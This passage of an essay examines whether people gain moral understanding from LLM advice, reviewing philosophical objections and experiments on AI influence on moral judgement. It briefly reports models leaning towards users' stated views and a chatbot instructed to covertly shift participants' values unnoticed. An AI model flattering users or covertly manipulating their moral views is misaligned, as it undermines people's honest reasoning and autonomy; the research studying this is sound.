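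Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, finds this too sweeping. Fisher says a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. LLMs can do this, but suitable guardrails can prevent it, so we have to judge each model by its own make-up, as we do with human speakers.

In its two laptop texts, GPT-4o wrote as fluently for the online buyer as for your uncle, so you can't infer from its eloquence that it has a settled view. That seems to support the critics, but it doesn't establish whether GPT-4o can tell a good reason from a bad one, since a barrister could also write fluently for both sides and might still know which was right.

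### Nobody to stand behind the advice

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, makes an objection that would hold even if every moral claim in a machine's output were true. He imagines Adam, whose father Zack is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, Zack will most likely die, and his organs could save three people. If they continue, Zack will most likely live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Adam installs an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it recommends, and sleeps easily that night.

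Sparrow calls this a caricature of moral reasoning. He sees nothing wrong with Brian, who uses an app to work out the cost of a mortgage, or Charles, who acts on a mechanic's advice about his car without further thought. Anybody competent could do Brian's sum for him. But the decision about Zack belongs to Adam, and if he regrets it, he will feel remorse about what he decided, not about how the app works.

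So far, this argument applies equally to letting a wise aunt decide. Sparrow's case against machines in particular depends on moral authority, an idea he takes from the philosopher Raimond Gaita. On this view, whether someone has something to say about a moral question depends on how they have lived and how seriously they speak, so the same thought can be profound coming from an admirable person and banal on a tea towel. Sparrow argues that a machine has no life that could show it understands what is at stake, and no face or voice by which we could tell wisdom from glibness. He concludes that it can advise us only in the way a book can.

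Sparrow accepts that theoretical advice, such as an explanation of expected utility, has the same value whatever its source. This is a large concession, since people have learned a good deal about ethics from books. But he adds that such advice is too often "motivationally inert". This remark should worry Landes and colleagues more than the charge of bullshit, because they hold that moral growth requires better motives. A woman who once had to decide about her own father's life support might move Adam in a way that a list of considerations would not.

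First-hand experience can also be informative. Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* describes a speed-dating study in which students read either a profile of the person they were about to meet or another student's account of meeting that person. They expected the profile to be more useful, but those who read the account predicted more accurately how their own date would go. However, they only read the account, so a book or a chatbot could also pass one on, although a chatbot could make one up.

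*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) extends the argument from moral advice to every kind of claim. Sparrow and Flenady follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that to assert something is to take on responsibility for defending it and acting accordingly. In one of his examples, a two-year-old confidently announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to leave. The child has said the words without grasping what they commit a speaker to. Sparrow and Flenady argue that nobody can hold a machine responsible, so it can't assert anything, and its output gives us no reason to believe it until a human vouches for it.

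They compare AI output to the squawks of a parrot trained to say "That is red!" at red things, another of Brandom's examples. If the parrot is reliable, you can infer that something red is nearby, much as you would from a measuring instrument. This leaves more room for deference than it first seems to, because people rely on instruments all the time once somebody has checked them. With moral advice, though, it is hard to say who has done the checking. The company that trained the chatbot doesn't know about your uncle, and McGrath's worry about how to test a moral adviser applies to the company's engineers as much as to you.

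### The colleague's joke

Landes and colleagues reply with an example that doesn't require them to defend the machine. Sonja, the woman from their rain example, is now a biologist writing up a study. She and Rahij have a running joke. Whenever they meet in the hall, one tells the other, "I read your new paper, you really messed up the stats". Rahij makes the joke while they are getting coffee, and Sonja thinks back to her draft and realises she did make a mistake in her analysis.

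Rahij hadn't read the paper and wasn't being serious. If Sonja had taken his word for it, she would have had no good grounds for her belief, even though it happened to be true. Instead, she went over the analysis in her head and saw the error, so her knowledge rests on the analysis and her own training.

Landes and colleagues then suppose that Sonja only thought she heard the joke, and that the sound was gibberish from a colleague's text-to-speech program that happened to resemble it. She would find the same mistake and know about it just as well. They contrast this with a case from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, in which a liar is so consistent that you can learn the truth by believing the opposite of what he says. There, you still depend on a regular connection between the liar's words and the facts, whereas Sonja doesn't depend on any such connection. So an LLM doesn't have to believe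 or understand its output for a user to learn a moral truth from it by inspiration, provided that the user assesses the reason for themselves.

This also answers Sparrow and Flenady, at least when the advice serves as inspiration. Sonja can vouch for the error herself, so nobody has to vouch for the gibberish. Similarly, if a chatbot's reply reminds you that you gave your uncle your word, and you see that this decides the matter, you can defend the conclusion to your sister without mentioning the chatbot.

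The example shows that people can learn from a source that understands nothing, but not how often they will or how often such a source will mislead them. Most of the times Rahij makes his joke, the statistics are presumably fine.

### What a user's check can miss

Sonja is unusually well placed to check the advice she gets, because she wrote the draft, has the training to recognise a statistical error, and can rerun the analysis if she has doubts. But when you assess a moral reason, you have to rely mainly on your own judgement, and that judgement may be what you wanted help with.

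If your check of an adviser's reasons is imperfect, the quality of the adviser still matters. Suppose you accept 9 out of 10 good reasons you read (the figures here are invented). The table shows what share of the reasons you accept would be bad, depending on how many bad reasons the adviser gives and how many of those you accept.

| Bad reasons you accept | Adviser's reasons are 20% bad | Adviser's reasons are 50% bad |
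|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3% | 10% |
| 4 in 10 | 10% | 31% |
| 8 in 10 | 18% | 47% |

A careful reader does about as well with the poor adviser as an average reader does with the good one. With the poor adviser, nearly half of the reasons that the reader in the bottom row accepts after checking are bad. The adviser's grasp of the subject is irrelevant only for a reader who never accepts a bad reason.

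Fluency makes this worse, because an LLM can phrase a bad reason as smoothly as a good one, and readers don't get the warning that clumsy wording would give them. For example, it takes a moment to notice the flaw in GPT-4o's line about your uncle seeing the online sale as "a smart financial move", which is that he might well think it smart and still be hurt.

A person can also check every reason correctly and still be misled by an omission. Suppose Adam's app had offered him considerations instead of a verdict. It might have listed three: three people would live, Zack's remaining years would be hard, and Zack spent his career arguing that people should do what is best for the greatest number. All three are true in Sparrow's story, but Sparrow also mentions that Zack often put his own family first, which matters if Adam is trying to work out what his father would want. Adam could examine the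 app's three points and find no flaw in them without learning that it had left this one out.

Adam at least knows his father and might think of the fourth point himself. Beginners are worse off. Peter, the man in Jones's example who can't recognise sexism unless it is blatant, could read a subtle explanation of why a remark was sexist and be unable to tell whether it was insightful or invented. He needs more help than most people but is less able to get it in the way Landes and colleagues recommend. He may have to defer to someone who does understand, or wait until he has learned more.

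### Worth considering, but not the last word

Landes and colleagues see part of this problem and add a condition they call legitimacy. In another version of their story, Sonja has unknowingly made a mistake in her statistics. Rahij jokes, "Did you check you ran the right statistical tests?" and she laughs and forgets about it. Later, Billy, who has extensive training in statistics and recently talked with her about when to use which test, asks the same question. This time she has good reason to check.

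They conclude that the output of an adviser meant to prompt thought has to seem worth the effort of considering while leaving the matter open. Users who see the adviser as a moral authority will stop thinking and may lose their skills, but if they think it is merely guessing, they will ignore it or give it the "dismissive eye roll" we reserve for known bullshitters.

This condition makes the speaker's understanding relevant again. Billy's question has legitimacy because it comes "from a place of expertise and sincerity", qualities that critics say machines lack. Once Sonja has found her error, her belief about it won't depend on Billy, but her decision to spend an afternoon looking for it does. If one in 50 of Rahij's jokes and one in 5 of Billy's questions pointed to a real mistake, and each took an hour to check, she would spend an average of 50 hours finding a mistake through the jokes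 and 5 through the questions. An adviser that doesn't understand the subject can still inspire people, but they will waste a lot of time checking what it says.

A machine could perhaps earn legitimacy through its record without understanding anything. A smoke alarm doesn't understand fire, and toast often sets it off, but it is right often enough that people get up and look. They don't conclude that the house is burning until they see or smell something. Similarly, if you have checked a chatbot's questions each time and they have repeatedly led you to things you had overlooked, you have a reason to consider the next one. But a good record also tempts people to stop checking. A new user has no record to go on, only the style of the reply, which may sound like Billy even when its content is no better grounded than Rahij's joke.

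### What evaluations find

The premise that AI doesn't understand the moral advice it gives is disputed. If understanding consists of abilities, as Hills thinks, researchers can at least test for some of them.

The easiest thing to test is whether people like the advice. Dillion and colleagues found in 2025 that an AI model could rival an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. The ethicist was Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' questions in the New York Times, and Scientific American reports that people rated the LLM's responses as more trustworthy, reliable and nuanced than his. But perceived expertise is a poor guide to whether advice helps. The same article describes experiments with a word search game, in which people advised by top scorers did no better than those advised by low scorers. The high ratings show that LLM advice easily seems legitimate, which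 makes the quality of its content more important.

Researchers have mostly measured that quality by looking at conclusions. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of LLMs. All but one scored the models' verdicts, and 75% compared those verdicts with a reference standard, such as the judgements of crowd workers. Only 39% assessed the quality of the reasoning, and none tested whether the reasons a model gave had produced its verdict. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral questions, so a verdict that matches the majority's isn't necessarily correct. Even a model that gave the right verdict every time could give reasons that would mislead someone who wanted to learn from its advice and applied them to another case.

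They also complain that nearly every test presents a tidy case that includes the morally relevant facts and little else, which they liken to doing 99% of the work for the model. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested how much this matters. They split moral competence into five tasks:

- spotting the relevant features of a case
- weighing them
- saying why they matter
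- reaching a conclusion
- recognising what further information would help

Lay people and six LLMs from 2024 and early 2025 did these tasks for 12 published cases. Then 590 raters compared pairs of answers and picked the better one for each task. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four. Its estimated score for spotting relevant features implies that raters would prefer its answer to a lay person's about 58% of the time.

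For a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues prepared 12 unpublished cases that avoided morally loaded wording and mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details. This time, 586 raters compared the answers. Three of the six models did significantly worse than lay people at spotting the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, and its score implies that raters would prefer its answer about 41% of the time. But no model did significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. Professional philosophers also took part and did no better than lay people on any task.

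These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The raters were members of the public, so the philosophers' result could mean that training in ethics doesn't help with such cases or that the raters couldn't recognise when it did. Kilov and colleagues also chose the best of several human answers for each case, which made the comparison harder for the models. Still, the contrast between the experiments matters to anyone asking for advice. When you type "I promised my uncle the laptop for $200, but I could get $300 online," you have already picked out the morally relevant facts. If you hadn't noticed that the promise mattered, you might have mentioned it halfway through a long message about shipping costs, or left it out.

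A more favourable result comes from Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* They reused MoReBench, a set of 1,000 dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points that a good analysis should cover. Models had done rather poorly when Chiu and colleagues, who built the benchmark, scored their open-ended answers against these lists. Zhu and Lazar instead gave the models the philosophers' own task of writing the list, and measured how much of each philosopher's list the model's list captured. These are some of their results for 100 cases:

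| Model | Open-ended answer | Model's own list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B (a small model) | 53.5% | 86.2% |

They also judged that 44% of the philosophers' marking criteria broke the benchmark's own rule about generality, and rewriting those criteria raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average. In 100 cases chosen because the philosophers' lists seemed to contain the most points the models had missed, the models' lists still had more than twice as many unique points.

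This is good evidence that frontier models can identify most of what matters in a dilemma when asked to list it. But the small model's list captured more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's did, which suggests that listing considerations is the easy part. Zhu and Lazar distinguish it from organising the considerations into a reasoned answer. Ordinary users usually get an open-ended answer, not a list, and GPT-5.4's open-ended answers covered about 20 points less of the philosophers' lists than its own lists did. Some of that gap is good editing, since a helpful reply doesn't mention everything. But a reply can also omit a consideration that the model could easily have supplied.

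*Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep their judgements when only the presentation changes. The researchers ran 48,000 simulated conversations, based on 200 dilemmas, with GPT-5.4 pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two Gemini models. In each conversation, a scripted user gave one reason for an action and one against it. The researchers varied the order of the reasons and whether they came in one message or two, and sometimes added a relevant new fact or a remark about the weather. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models tested, scored every reply, including its own, from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it"). In a sample, its scores exactly matched those of human raters 86% of the time.

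The weather made no difference to the recommendation, and relevant new facts mostly did, as they should. But reversing the order of the two reasons switched the recommendation in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model, and splitting them across two messages switched it in 10% to 24%. When the reasons came in separate messages, the models tended to favour the later one. Three of the four models also leaned towards the view the user had stated, a form of sycophancy.

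Tennant and colleagues compare this to a model that gets 4 for 3 + 1 and 5 for 1 + 3. The comparison is a bit harsh, because they chose dilemmas on which reasonable people could disagree, and when the reasons are nearly balanced, a slight influence can change the verdict. A person who adds a reason in a second message may also be hinting that it is the one that bothers them. Even so, if mentioning the $300 before the promise would have reversed the recommendation, that recommendation deserves little weight. The reasons in the reply are less affected because you can still judge their quality, though a different order might have given you a different selection of them.

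### If the model did understand

Suppose a future model clearly had all the abilities on Hills's list. It could explain why your promise to your uncle matters, apply that reason to a stranger, and recognize when the reason no longer applies. Someone who deferred to this model would be right more often, especially in unfamiliar cases, which would be good for the people their decisions affect. But like Eleanor, who took her friend's word about eating meat, they might be unable to explain why they were right.

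An adviser that understood what it was saying would choose better reasons and answer follow-up questions better, though any given reason would be worth no more to a user who checks it. If Sonja asks the text-to-speech program which test she got wrong, she will hear more gibberish. Billy can tell her, ask what her data look like, and admit it if her test turns out to be fine. Likewise, if you told an adviser that your uncle planned to resell the laptop that afternoon, one that understood promises could help you work out whether that released you from yours, while one that had only picked up the usual phrases might keep talking about his gratitude.

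Sparrow would still object. Even a model that understood promises would never have given anything up to keep one, and he struggles to imagine a machine that could feel remorse for giving bad advice. How much this matters depends on what the person wants. If you want to know what you have overlooked about the laptop, you don't need an adviser that can feel remorse. Adam might want that kind of help too, but he might also want to hear from somebody who has made the same decision about a parent and lived with it.

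## What moves people when an AI advises them

Most people say they prefer human advice on moral questions. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, showed 642 people dilemmas from Appiah's newspaper column. Some saw only the dilemmas, and 72.6% of them said they would rather ask a human expert than an AI such as ChatGPT. Others also read Appiah's answers and answers by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from March 2023. With labels showing who wrote each answer, 53.2% preferred Appiah's advice, compared with 46.3% without labels, so the labels account for about 7 points. Some of the fall from 72.6% comes from a change of question, since choosing whom to ask is different from comparing two finished answers.

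None of these people had to say what they would do. Researchers have to ask people for their moral judgements to find out whether AI advice changes those judgements. They also have to work out what caused any change before they can tell whether it has anything to do with moral growth.

### The adviser's name and record

Landes, Francis and Everett ran three experiments on this. In Study 1, 189 people in the UK read six everyday dilemmas, including the one about the laptop, each with a passage of advice. Some participants thought ChatGPT-4o had written the advice, and others thought it came from "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". In fact, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o wrote all of it. People who read egoistic advice answered about 13 points closer to the egoistic end of the 100-point scale than people who read altruistic advice. The supposed author made no significant difference.

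With 189 people, that result is rather imprecise. The margin of error on the difference between the labels is about 11 points either way, nearly as large as the effect of the advice. But Wolff's doctoral dissertation, *What Should (A)I Do?* (2026), reports four more experiments, one with 1,168 people, and none found a meaningful difference between advice labelled as AI and advice labelled as human. When the two advisers disagreed, Wolff's participants went by what the advice said and how helpful it seemed.

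In Study 2, Landes and colleagues gave 490 people direct evidence of how helpful the adviser was. Each person answered either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car, then asked "AdviceAI" questions of their own. AdviceAI was GPT-4o, instructed to be either very helpful or useless in a way that looked useful. When somebody asked the useless version how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, it suggested daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. Everyone then returned to their original dilemma and read one of the passages from Study 1, believing AdviceAI had written it.

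People noticed the difference in quality, rating the helpful version's advice at 38.0 and the useless version's at −33.4 on a scale from −50 to 50. But this difference didn't affect how far the advice moved them. The gap between people who read altruistic advice and people who read egoistic advice widened by about 24 points after the helpful version's advice, and by slightly more after the useless version's. Given the margin of error, a good record could have added at most 5 points.

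These participants had seen AdviceAI recommend potted plants for a workplace dispute, and its later advice still changed their minds. That looks more like inspiration than deference. But their ratings of the useless version rose to about zero after the final advice, so they may just have thought that the final advice was right.

### What people say moved them

In Study 1, participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100) but followed the advice of both equally. People can evidently trust one adviser less than another and still be influenced by it just as much.

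People are also poor judges of how much an AI's advice influences them. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, had participants read a statement from ChatGPT for or against sacrificing one life to save five. Participants' judgements leaned towards the statement they had read, even when they knew that a chatbot had written it. Yet 80% said it hadn't influenced them, according to the Scimex science news item *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*

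Most of that 80% could be right, because an average can shift when only a minority change their minds. The researchers described better evidence to the University of Southern Denmark. They also asked people what they would have judged without the advice, and the answers differed depending on which advice people had read. The groups differed only in the advice they happened to get, so they should have had similar views beforehand. Some people were therefore misremembering or misjudging what they would have thought.

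The same gap appears in conversations. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed four moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements and four with a control agent that was not. Their judgements moved 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations in the intended direction after the directive conversations and didn't move after the others. But they rated the two agents equally convincing and didn't notice that one was trying to persuade them. The change was narrower than a change of moral outlook, since it didn't extend to how participants wanted to punish the acts.

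So you can't tell whether you are deferring just by asking yourself. If you think the chatbot's reasons persuaded you to sell to your uncle, you may be right, but you might think so even if they had made no difference.

### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

In Study 3, Landes and colleagues tested this by changing the reasons. They had 663 people use the helpful version of AdviceAI and then gave all of them egoistic advice about their dilemma. One group read the passage from the earlier studies, which mentioned market opportunities and future tech upgrades. Another read a blunt recommendation to sell the laptop for more money, followed by a restatement of the dilemma to make the length similar. The third group read absurd reasons, such as that laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated at $200, and that fortune-telling squirrels favour the higher price.

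People who got only the recommendation moved 6.9 points towards the egoistic option. Those who got the good reasons did not move significantly further. Those who got the absurd reasons moved 6.9 points the other way, towards keeping the promise.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer, but not blindly. They think people check advice just carefully enough to see that nothing is obviously wrong with it, and move towards what it recommends if it "seems good enough". This would explain why the adviser's record didn't matter, since people were checking each answer separately, and why squirrels ruined the effect. Landes and colleagues compare this to how people glance over AI-written computer code or a low-stakes email for signs of trouble and then use it. They think this is a bad way to take moral advice, because somebody who checks only for obvious errors is unlikely to learn much from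 the advice.

Participants themselves, however, largely said that the AI hadn't affected their answers, and they rejected the idea that its recommendation alone was a reason to change. Those who had read the good reasons were more likely than those who had read no reasons to say that the advice raised new considerations and made them rethink.

The heuristic is plausible, but it could explain almost any result unless researchers can predict which advice will pass the check. In Wolff's experiment with 1,168 people, all the advice came with an explanation written with ChatGPT. Some of it was deontological, appealing to rules such as not killing, and some was utilitarian, appealing to the best overall outcome. Compared with a group that got no advice, people who read the deontological advice chose the deontological option more often, while the utilitarian advice had little effect. One could say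 the utilitarian advice failed the check, but it gave no obviously bad reason. Perhaps people test advice partly against what they already believe. Liu and Moore (2025), in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, found that people were more willing to act on an AI's verdict when it fitted their prior beliefs, though stated willingness may differ from actual influence here too.

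### When reasons do seem to matter

In a larger experiment with a much harsher dilemma, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl also found that reasons did not make advice more persuasive. In *Justification optional* (2026), 1,269 people read advice with or without an argument and judged whether it is right to push a stranger off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. They accepted advice with an argument no more readily than advice without one, whether they believed it came from a chatbot or a human moral adviser. The preprint, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), used answers ChatGPT gave in December 2022.

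Krügel and his co-authors suggest that advice gives people an easy way out of a dilemma. Unlike the "good enough" reading, which describes how people check an answer, this explains why they want one. If it is right, advice should matter most when the choice is painful. Consistent with this, Wolff's participants found high-conflict decisions easier when they had advice. But few people are desperate to escape a decision about $100, so relief probably doesn't explain the laptop results.

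An experiment in Moscow seems to contradict both studies. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) adapted Solomon Asch's experiments on how people go along with a group that gives wrong answers. The researchers divided 165 people into four groups and gave them 18 dilemmas, nearly all about letting one person die to save five. In 12 of these, three groups first heard answers that went against the usual moral view: one from six actors on a video call, one from an AI, and one from an AI that added a sentence or two of justification. The fourth, a control group, answered alone. The AI was a set of recordings in a robotic voice, which an assistant played, so no language model took part.

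Lower scores on the researchers' index mean more conformity. The group that heard the AI's reasons averaged 1.23 and the group that heard only its answers averaged 1.56, a large difference of 0.8 standard deviations. The group with the human majority averaged 1.12, which is not significantly different from the average of the group that heard the AI's reasons.

It is hard to tell what this index measures. In one passage, Venerina and colleagues define conformity as the share of critical dilemmas on which a participant agreed with the AI or the group, but the reported averages are above 1, so they can't be shares. In another, they define the index as the average distance between a participant's answers and the "predicted" answers, which they took from the control group. But nobody had influenced the control group, and the researchers wrote the AI's answers to contradict it. Suppose the control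 group rates an act at 2 on the five-point scale and the AI's answer corresponds to 5. A participant who conforms by answering 4 is 2 points from the control group and 1 point from the AI. Under this definition, a low score would therefore mean that the person had resisted, and the AI's reasons would have made people less likely to conform.

The researchers probably measured distance from the scripted answers but described the measure wrongly. Their interviews fit the result they report. A participant who heard only the AI's answers called it "simply a soulless machine", and another thought it hadn't been fully trained. One who heard its reasons had considered an act categorically wrong until the AI pointed out that everyone involved was in the same position. The paper is also inconsistent about the scripted answers, calling them deontological but quoting a justification about preserving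 more lives. It gives no index score for the control group, so even on the favourable reading it doesn't show that the AI's bare answers moved anyone.

If reasons really did increase agreement in Moscow, the differences between the experiments suggest why.

| | Landes and colleagues, Study 3 | *Justification optional* | Venerina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma | Laptop or used car | Footbridge | 18 dilemmas, mostly life and death |
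| Delivery | Text, after a chat with GPT-4o | Screenshot of ChatGPT 3.5 | Recorded robotic voice |
| Pieces of advice against the person's likely view | One | At most one | 12 |
| Bare advice as long as reasoned advice? | Yes | No | No |
| Added effect of reasons | None detected | None detected | More agreement, if the index means what the authors intend |

Repetition may be the most important difference. One odd answer could be a fluke or a subtle point, but after several in a row from a flat robotic voice, people start to think the machine is broken. A short justification could keep the answers credible. On this view, the reasons persuaded people because they kept the advice "good enough", whereas a recommendation to sell a laptop for more money was good enough without them.

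The repetition also gave people a chance to learn. The dilemmas were so similar that somebody who heard a principle about minimising harm in the third could apply it in the fourth before the AI spoke, which would be much closer to inspiration. If the reasons only made the AI sound competent, people should return to their usual answers in new cases once it stops giving advice, but if they had learned a principle, they should keep applying it.

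### When the AI argues against you

In all these experiments, the AI gave advice without being told what the person thought. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) instead had the AI argue against each person's answer. They asked 56 younger adults and 74 adults aged 65 to 83 about the footbridge dilemma and the switch dilemma, in which you can save five people by diverting the trolley towards one. Participants then watched a recording of GPT-4o (autumn 2024 version) arguing for the opposite view from five perspectives. They read the argument aloud and answered again.

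About 32% of participants reversed their judgement in the switch dilemma and 37% in the footbridge dilemma. Older adults reversed somewhat more often, though that difference could be due to chance. In the footbridge dilemma, the older adults who reversed had scored lower on most of the cognitive tests. Neither trust in AI nor previous LLM use predicted who reversed. People who found the decision difficult were more likely to reverse, as were those who felt unsure of their first answer in the switch dilemma.

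Tamura and colleagues think their participants evaluated the argument itself instead of relying on a general attitude to AI. They also suggest that people with fewer cognitive resources may have used the "good enough" check. Each explanation could be true of different people. Someone who struggles to answer five arguments may give in without finding any of them convincing.

These rates probably overstate the argument's effect. On the six-point scale, moving from 3, "somewhat inappropriate", to 4, "somewhat appropriate", counts as a reversal. Unsure people tend to answer near the middle, and some would cross it if simply asked again. The experimenter also reminded each person of their answer just before showing an argument against it, which could feel like a hint to change it. No group answered twice without a counterargument, so nobody knows how many would have reversed anyway. This also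 weakens the finding about confidence, because unsure people change their answers more often for many reasons.

### Is it deference?

People moved after the AI's advice, and Landes and colleagues conclude by elimination that they moved because the AI had recommended something. The adviser's record didn't matter, so people weren't responding to its credibility. Advice with good reasons persuaded them no more than advice with none, so they weren't responding to the reasons either. This argument works only if nothing else could have moved them and the reasons really made no difference.

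A recommendation without reasons can still make people think. If AdviceAI tells you to sell the laptop for more money, you may ask yourself why, and soon think of the extra $100 or remember that your uncle is relaxed and could find another laptop. You would then have changed your mind because of reasons you thought of and assessed yourself. The recommendation would have worked like the finger pointing at the window in Rahij and Sonja's example. Study 3 can't rule this out, because it asked participants whether AdviceAI's reasons had made them rethink their answer, which misses anyone who rethought it for reasons of their own.

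The good reasons may also have been too weak to add anything. People in Study 1 rated the quality of egoistic advice at 39.2 out of 100, against 78.9 for altruistic advice, and Study 3 used only egoistic advice. The main point of the laptop advice was that $300 is more than $200, which everybody already knew from the dilemma. A careful reader who thought "future tech upgrades" was a poor excuse for breaking a promise would not have been swayed by it, and would have been using good judgement rather than deferring.

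The version without reasons was not entirely neutral either. The restatement described the online sale as "a new opportunity" and the uncle's side of the bargain as "a financial transaction", and it mentioned an agreement but not a promise. Someone who reads the story in those terms may well see less wrong with taking the $300.

The null result is also less precise than it sounds. Going by the published averages, people who got good reasons moved about 10 points, and people who got none moved 6.9. A rough calculation from the same figures puts the effect of the reasons between −1 and 7 points. At the top of that range, the reasons would have moved people as much as the recommendation itself did.

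Study 3 also had no group that answered twice without advice. People might give a slightly more selfish answer the second time, perhaps because they have already been generous once. In Study 2, altruistic and egoistic advice moved people in opposite directions, which shows that advice matters, but all of that advice included reasons. So we don't know how much of the 6.9 points came from the bare recommendation.

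Calling this deference has a more basic problem. People usually defer because they think the adviser is likely to be right. Someone who would move just as far for an adviser that prescribes interpretive dance isn't really treating its advice as evidence. They may be moving towards the last suggestion they heard, or doing what they think the experimenter wants, since the participants believed they were helping to test AdviceAI. That would be no better for moral growth than deference, but it would need a different remedy. A warning that chatbots are unreliable might help someone who trusts them too much, but it would do little for someone who is influenced without trusting them.

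The strongest evidence that people respond mainly to an AI's recommendation is that two quite different experiments, with 663 and 1,269 people, failed to find an added effect of reasons. It would be surprising if people's own reflection had matched the effect of the AI's reasons both times. Still, both studies used short arguments from models that are now old, and newer models can probably give less obvious reasons. Better reasons will change little if that view is right, but current models may persuade people more, and in a better way, if the earlier reasons were just too weak.

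### An experiment that could tell

A better experiment would separate the effects of the recommendation, the reasons, and people's own thinking. Each participant would answer a dilemma, see material meant to test one of these influences, and answer again.

| What the group sees | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The dilemma again | How far people move just from being asked twice |
| The dilemma again, with a request to list points on each side | What their own thinking does without advice |
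| A bare recommendation | What a recommendation does in total |
| A bare recommendation while they keep a long number in mind | What it does when they have little capacity to think |
| Reasons without a recommendation | What the reasons do alone |
| A recommendation with reasons | Whether the two add up |

If a bare recommendation works by making people think, it should work less well on people who are busy remembering a number. If people simply go along with the recommendation, remembering a number should make no difference or even increase the effect. The researchers would need to use both altruistic and egoistic advice, and to choose reasons that other people had rated as strong but rarely thought of on their own. They should also give some groups the adviser that recommends potted plants. Study 2 combined that adviser with reasons, and Study 3 combined bare recommendations with a helpful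 adviser, but nobody has tried a bare recommendation from an adviser that people know to be useless.

After the second answer, the researchers could reveal that a coin toss had decided which side the AI took, and ask again. Moving back towards the first answer would suggest deference, but stubborn people would keep their second answer whether or not they had deferred, so the researchers would need a comparison. They could have the AI state a fact that participants can't check, such as the average price of a particular laptop, then reveal that the price was also chosen at random. How far people move back towards their first estimate of the price would show how fully they give up a belief that had nothing else to support it.

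All this would take nearly 5,000 participants, because reliably detecting a difference of 3 points would require around 830 in each of the six groups, compared with about 220 in Study 3. The researchers might also contact participants again weeks later, since *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) treats lasting change as a sign that people have internalised a view.

Without further advice, participants could judge a changed case, such as one where the promise was made to a stranger instead of an uncle. They couldn't settle it just by repeating what the AI had recommended, so this might be both the most informative question to add and the easiest.

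## What remains after the conversation ends

Most of the experiments so far measured people's judgements within minutes of the advice, but for *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Pengzhao Lyu and three co-authors waited two weeks. They turned GPT-4o into a deontological chatbot, which argued from moral rules, and a utilitarian one, which argued from outcomes.

Participants first judged 20 dilemmas on their own. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots, assigned at random, and judged each dilemma again after discussing it. They averaged about 2.5 exchanges per dilemma. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 once more without a chatbot. Of the 160 people who started, 34 dropped out and the researchers excluded two, leaving 124.

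### Scoring two leanings separately

If someone comes to approve of killing one person to save five, they may have started to care more about the five or to mind killing less. Counting the sacrifices they approve of can't distinguish between the two. Lyu and colleagues therefore used process dissociation, a method that the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013.

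The method compares incongruent and congruent dilemmas. In an invented example, a mountain guide can cut a climber's rope, which will kill the climber. If this saves the other five climbers, the dilemma is incongruent, because concern for outcomes favours cutting the rope and reluctance to do harm opposes it. If it only gets the group down an hour sooner, the dilemma is congruent, because both leanings oppose cutting the rope.

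The method assumes that a person goes by outcomes with probability *U*. If they don't, they reject the harm out of reluctance to do harm with probability *D*, and otherwise accept it. In a congruent dilemma, either leaning leads to rejection:

P(reject | congruent) = *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*

In an incongruent dilemma, only reluctance to do harm does:

P(reject | incongruent) = (1 − *U*) × *D*

Solving these for the two leanings gives:

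*U* = P(reject | congruent) − P(reject | incongruent)

*D* = P(reject | incongruent) ÷ (1 − *U*)

Suppose Anna and Ben each reject 8 of 10 congruent harms and 5 of 10 incongruent ones. For both, *U* is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and *D* is 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.71. After talking to a chatbot, they answer differently:

| | Congruent harms rejected | Incongruent harms rejected | *U* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
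| Both, before | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Anna, after | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Ben, after | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

Anna and Ben now each approve of 7 out of 10 sacrifices. But Anna has become more concerned with outcomes, while Ben has become more willing to do harm, even when it achieves little.

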